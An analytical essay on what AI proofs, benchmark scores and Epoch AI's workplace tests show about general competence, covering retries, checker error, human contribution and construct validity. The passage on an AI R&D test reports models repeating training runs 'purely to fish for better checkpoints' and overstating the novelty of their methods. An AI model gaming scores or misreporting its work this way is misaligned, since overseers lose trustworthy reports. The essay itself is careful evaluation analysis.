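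Retries can hide failures too. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. A model that usually fails can therefore solve most problems if a harness runs it 50 times on each and can recognize a correct answer. The real gain is usually smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

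OpenAI's October release had a known success rate of about 9%. Few mathematicians could solve 9% of a long list of open problems spending a few hours on each, so the rate isn't low in itself. But a success rate depends on which problems were attempted, and OpenAI did not publish its full list.

### Nine out of ten

First Proof published its failures, but each round had only ten problems. ProofCouncil answered nine of them correctly in October. To find how low its underlying success rate could be, one looks for the rate p at which a score of nine or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

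10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.555.

For the upper end, one looks for the rate at which a score of nine or fewer would be equally rare:

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.997.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's seven correct answers gives 35% to 93%, so ProofCouncil's lead of two problems is weak evidence that its harness helped. Even ten correct answers out of ten would have been compatible with a true success rate of 69%. Astra's 49 out of 50 in physics gives a much narrower interval, from 89% to nearly 100%.

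All these intervals treat the problems as a random sample from a larger collection, but the organizers of First Proof and TheoPhysEval chose their problems. They therefore understate the uncertainty about how AI would perform on a new research problem.

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Repeated runs average out the chance variation in a model's answers, but not the variation due to the choice of questions. The way people run a test can matter more than either source of variation. For a version of Claude released in October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on this benchmark, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt.

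### When checkers make mistakes

A count of successes is also only as good as the checking. Suppose a system submits 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are right, and that referees accept 95% of right proofs and 5% of wrong ones. They accept 190 right proofs and 40 wrong ones, so

190 / (190 + 40) ≈ 83%

of the accepted proofs are right. The referees made the correct decision 95% of the time, yet about one accepted proof in six is wrong.

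The result depends heavily on how many of the submissions are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 proofs are right, the same referees accept 19 of those and 49 wrong ones.

| Share of submissions that are right | Share of accepted proofs that are right, with one referee | With two independent referees who must both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |
| 2% | 28% | 88% |

The last column is optimistic, because when one specialist misses a well-hidden error, another often will too. Checkers built from the same model that produced the work are probably even less independent. Aletheia's own verifier passed 200 gradable answers to Erdős problems, but fewer than a third were even technically correct.

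A proof assistant's kernel accepts practically no wrong proofs, so essentially everything it accepts is a valid proof of the formal statement, however bad the submissions are. People still have to decide whether that is the right statement. They can make mistakes, as referees do, so the quality of the submissions again affects how far their approval can be trusted, though they have far less to read.

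When a perfect checker filters a model's answers and attempts are cheap, flawless published results are almost no evidence that the model is usually right. Suppose one model succeeds once in a hundred attempts and another succeeds 99 times. If Lean filters both, their published proofs will be equally flawless, and the weaker model will just need more computing. GPT-6 Astra's ten First Proof answers cost $36, so a hundred attempts at one problem would cost about $360 at that rate, not counting the cost of formalization.

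### Work that no kernel can check

Without a proof-checking kernel, somebody has to read a hundred attempts to find the good one, and may pick the wrong one. Most professional work is closer to this situation than to mathematics, because no program can check, for example, whether a research plan is worth following.

Checkability also affects how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led a model to succeed at a task, so the developer needs a reliable way to recognize success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. AI is therefore likely to be better at mathematics than at most other demanding work. Epoch AI's *How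 close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) adds that benchmarks also favor easily checked work, because designers prefer clean tasks that a program can grade.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, and the length of task that the best models can manage is still growing exponentially. But as Newsroom America reports, METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and what METR's staff find useful is partly a matter of taste, but both tasks depend on judgement that no program can easily check.

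Machine-learning research is an intermediate case, because a new training method has a measurable score but the score varies from run to run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on specialized processors to invent a training method. The comparison was a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15% of that method's gains, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

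Reporting only the best of several runs is misleading. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true score. In mathematics, by contrast, trying ten times and keeping the proof that Lean accepts is legitimate, because repeated attempts can't make an invalid proof valid. Owen and Bye found the problem only by reviewing the submissions and transcripts. They also found that the models overstated the novelty of their methods and barely acknowledged existing work, much as ProofCouncil left out Schwartz.

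Quick feedback also matters in long projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks and gives models thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5, the best model tested, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. A model can get such a low result while meeting most of the criteria. For example, a model that met each of 30 independent criteria with probability 90% would meet them all only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the time. But on 31 tasks no model scored above 50%, so the failures were not all near misses.

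One false step also ruins a long proof. If each of 200 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only about a 13% chance. But Lean reports the step that failed, so the model can repair it before going on. By contrast, someone who misreads an email in the first week of a project may not discover the mistake until the end.

### Who did the work?

People often credit a model with a result that a larger system produced. Systems that used GPT-6 Astra scored from four to nine in First Proof's October round, so a single score cannot show how Astra would perform in a different system.

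An expert's contribution is even harder to separate from the model's. Alpöge chose the direction of Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, and such a choice can matter a lot. Suppose a problem has fifty plausible approaches, only one of which works, and the budget allows a serious attempt at one. Choosing at random succeeds 2% of the time. An expert who can rule out all but five raises this to 20%, and nobody could detect this contribution by reading the finished proof. The example does not measure Alpöge's share, which nobody has estimated.

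Experiments can separate some of these contributions. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People working with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was the same and the researchers assigned the models randomly, the difference most likely came from the model.

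Mathematicians could do something similar with a set of unpublished problems, comparing the model alone, the model in a harness, the expert alone and the expert with the model, and counting every attempt. This is hardly possible with famous open problems, because once someone has published a solution, nobody can repeat the search under the same conditions.

### The case for a wider inference

The successes still count despite these objections. A system with no mathematical ability could not prove VP ≠ VNP, no matter how many times it tried. A single verified proof of a famous conjecture is therefore strong evidence that the system can do mathematics at that level under some conditions, even if nobody knows how often it can do so.

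The range of results also suggests that the systems have learned more than a few tricks. The results include theorems about prime numbers, fluids, circuits and polynomials, and TheoPhysEval's problems extend to bacterial ecology and black holes. Unlike a chess program, which can beat every human player but do nothing else, the language models behind many of these results can also write software and answer questions about law.

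The objection about hidden human help is weaker where the model received only one prompt, as it did for nearly every paper in OpenAI's October release and for GPT-6 Astra's answers in TheoPhysEval. People chose and stated the problems but didn't steer the model towards the answers.

Memorization also explains little of these results. The contributors to First Proof had not published their solutions, and the conjectures that had been open for decades had no complete proof to memorize.

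Progress has been rapid outside mathematics too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Because the models might have remembered advice about the nearly ten-year-old game, the researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games in the sequel and 17% in the original. That setting is easier in the sequel, so this comparison does not show that prior knowledge was useless, but the model clearly did not depend on it. The best human players still win about 95% of games in the sequel and 85% in the original.

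Computer use has also improved. In February 2026, when Epoch AI tried to get ChatGPT's browsing agent to copy an article into a newsletter, the agent made up the footnotes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page introducing the model, later reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has kept rising too. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from a high of 169 in late October.

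Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, makes the strongest claim. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 has almost reached it. He made this judgement after using the model extensively, and his definition excludes most actual jobs. He also says that important gaps remain, but that they are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

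Together, these results are good evidence that the models have broad abilities. They are weaker evidence that the models are reliable across that range, because nearly all the measured successes involve a goal someone else had stated and a result someone could check.

### Does mathematical ability carry over?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tests whether training a model on mathematics improves its other abilities. It uses an index that is positive if other abilities improve along with mathematics and negative if they get worse. The other tasks include science questions, coding, planning, conversation and following instructions. Gains in mathematics carried over to these tasks in some models but not in others. They carried over consistently better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model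 learns to imitate worked solutions.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found a similar pattern using five mathematical and eight general benchmarks. Training on short solutions mostly failed to improve general reasoning. Reinforcement learning helped significantly, and so did training on long solutions in which the model works through a problem and reflects on its own steps.

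Both studies found that transfer from mathematics to other tasks happens and depends on the training method. Since companies now rely heavily on long reasoning and reinforcement learning, the results somewhat favour inferring broader competence from mathematical success. But both studies are from July 2025, well before the models that produced the major theorems, and many of their general benchmarks also have answers that a program can grade. They are therefore stronger evidence of transfer to other checkable tasks than to work that depends on judgement.

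A user choosing a model needs to know whether the one that is best at mathematics is also best at other things. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical version of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, leads their benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, but is bad at software engineering. Both models are near the frontier in several fields, so mathematical ability seems to predict roughly how good a model is elsewhere, but not which of the leading models is better at a particular job.

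Psychologists have long studied this kind of inference as a question of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out several kinds of evidence for it. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity if they do not correlate with scores on tests of different ones.

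First Proof's content is excellent for measuring the ability to prove short research lemmas, because the lemmas come from working mathematicians. It is incomplete as a measure of research ability, because it covers only proofs. No one has yet published evidence that First Proof scores predict how much a system helps a mathematician over a year.

Most AI benchmarks have weaker foundations. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 of them. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and just under half offered no justification or evidence that they measured it. A benchmark without a validation study can still measure something real, as a list of open problems does, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far, at least for the tests discussed here, when it concludes that these flaws make many benchmarks largely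 useless. Without such a study, though, users have less reason to give the score a general name such as "reasoning".

Researchers have begun to study whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) asks what could justify the claim that a model has "mathematical reasoning abilities", and rejects personal impressions as unscalable and unscientific. Mollick's judgement of Fable 5.2 is such an impression. It may be right, and an experienced user can notice things that a benchmark misses, but nobody else can check how he weighed successes against failures.

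Benchmarks of paid work seem to test general competence more directly. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expected higher scores to go along with greater usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, one of the three benchmarks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

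### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI then tried a more realistic test, giving models tasks from its own work and grading the output as it would an employee's. Mantell and Stewart write that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would receive. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

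In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's staff listed the requirements for each task, and a model's score was the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. However, a human would have had to revise or reject every submission, and the requirements that the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score does not mean that AI could do 65% of the work.

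One of the failures came from GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 49 of 50 physics problems. Asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models, without noticing that its own set-up had caused them. The calculations in TheoPhysEval require far more specialized knowledge than this pilot did, but physicists had already made sure that those problems were sound. In the pilot, Astra had to check for itself whether its result made sense, and it failed to do so.

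In another task, Epoch AI showed Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style and asked it for a graphic. The model's chart had too much information to read easily, while a human designer produced a simple one. Models generally did best on coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required inferring a pattern from examples or using broader judgement.

Epoch AI tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. This is direct evidence that models with similar benchmark scores can perform quite differently at work.

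In the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That is a serious weakness for any harness without a kernel, which depends on a model's judgement to choose the best of several attempts. In mathematics, a harness can use Lean to make that choice without this bias.

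The study's tasks come from one small research organization, Epoch AI, whose staff also set the standard, so a model may lose marks for not matching their taste. There are few tasks, and each model attempted each one only once in October, so part of the difference between two models could be luck. The test also excludes the human feedback an employee would normally receive, though in the February trial Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an unusable article even after two rounds of comments.

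The choice of tasks also makes the models look slightly worse. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense in a test meant to find what AI still can't do. But if testers keep dropping tasks that models pass, the finding that no model can do the work will stay true for longer than it should.

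The best average was 65% in October and 82% in November, so such a headline may soon be out of date if the two rounds used similar tasks and standards. Going from 82% to 100% may still be harder than going from 65% to 82%, because the remaining requirements probably need the most judgement.

### How far each inference goes

One can state the value of a theorem as evidence about general competence more exactly. Bayes's rule compares how likely the theorem would be under two hypotheses:

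new odds = old odds × P(theorem | generally competent) / P(theorem | good only at mathematics).

Suppose a system is equally likely to be generally competent or competent only in mathematics, and that it would prove the theorem with probability 90% in the first case and 80% in the second. If it proves the theorem, the odds become 9 to 8, and the probability of general competence rises from 50% to only about 53%. A harder theorem does not necessarily help, because it may lower both probabilities without changing their ratio.

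A human mathematician who proves a major theorem has almost always also learned to choose problems, notice when a result looks wrong and explain an argument to colleagues. The Fields medallists made a similar point about proofs and understanding. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows that an AI system can have some of these abilities without others.

There is very strong evidence that a system can prove research-level theorems, as long as "system" includes the harness and any expert who guided it. Models that worked from a single prompt can prove such theorems themselves once someone has stated the problem.

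First Proof and TheoPhysEval counted every failure, so their results moderately support the claim that the best systems will usually solve similar problems. The physics figure is more reliable, at least for calculations that an expert can finish in about a day. Neither score applies to famous open problems, where GPT-6 Astra's first attempts resolved only two of Bloom's 68 conjectures.

Competence at mathematics or physics as a whole also requires finding good questions, building theories and explaining results. The evidence from First Proof and TheoPhysEval on AI's ability to do these things is either unfavourable or anecdotal.

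The theorems are a reason to expect AI to perform well on tasks outside mathematics and physics that have clear goals and quick checks, and direct tests of coding and data analysis mostly confirm this. They give little reason to expect AI to work reliably without supervision where success is a matter of judgement. Hong tested this kind of work directly, and the best models still fell short in November 2026.

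How much a model's failure rate matters depends on how someone plans to use the model. A mathematician with a Lean proof and a carefully vetted statement doesn't need to know it. But it matters to a manager who plans to use the model's research without reading it, and it can't be worked out from correct theorems alone, however many there are. To measure it, the manager would have to list typical tasks in advance, count every attempt, and have the results graded by people who don't know which ones came from a machine.
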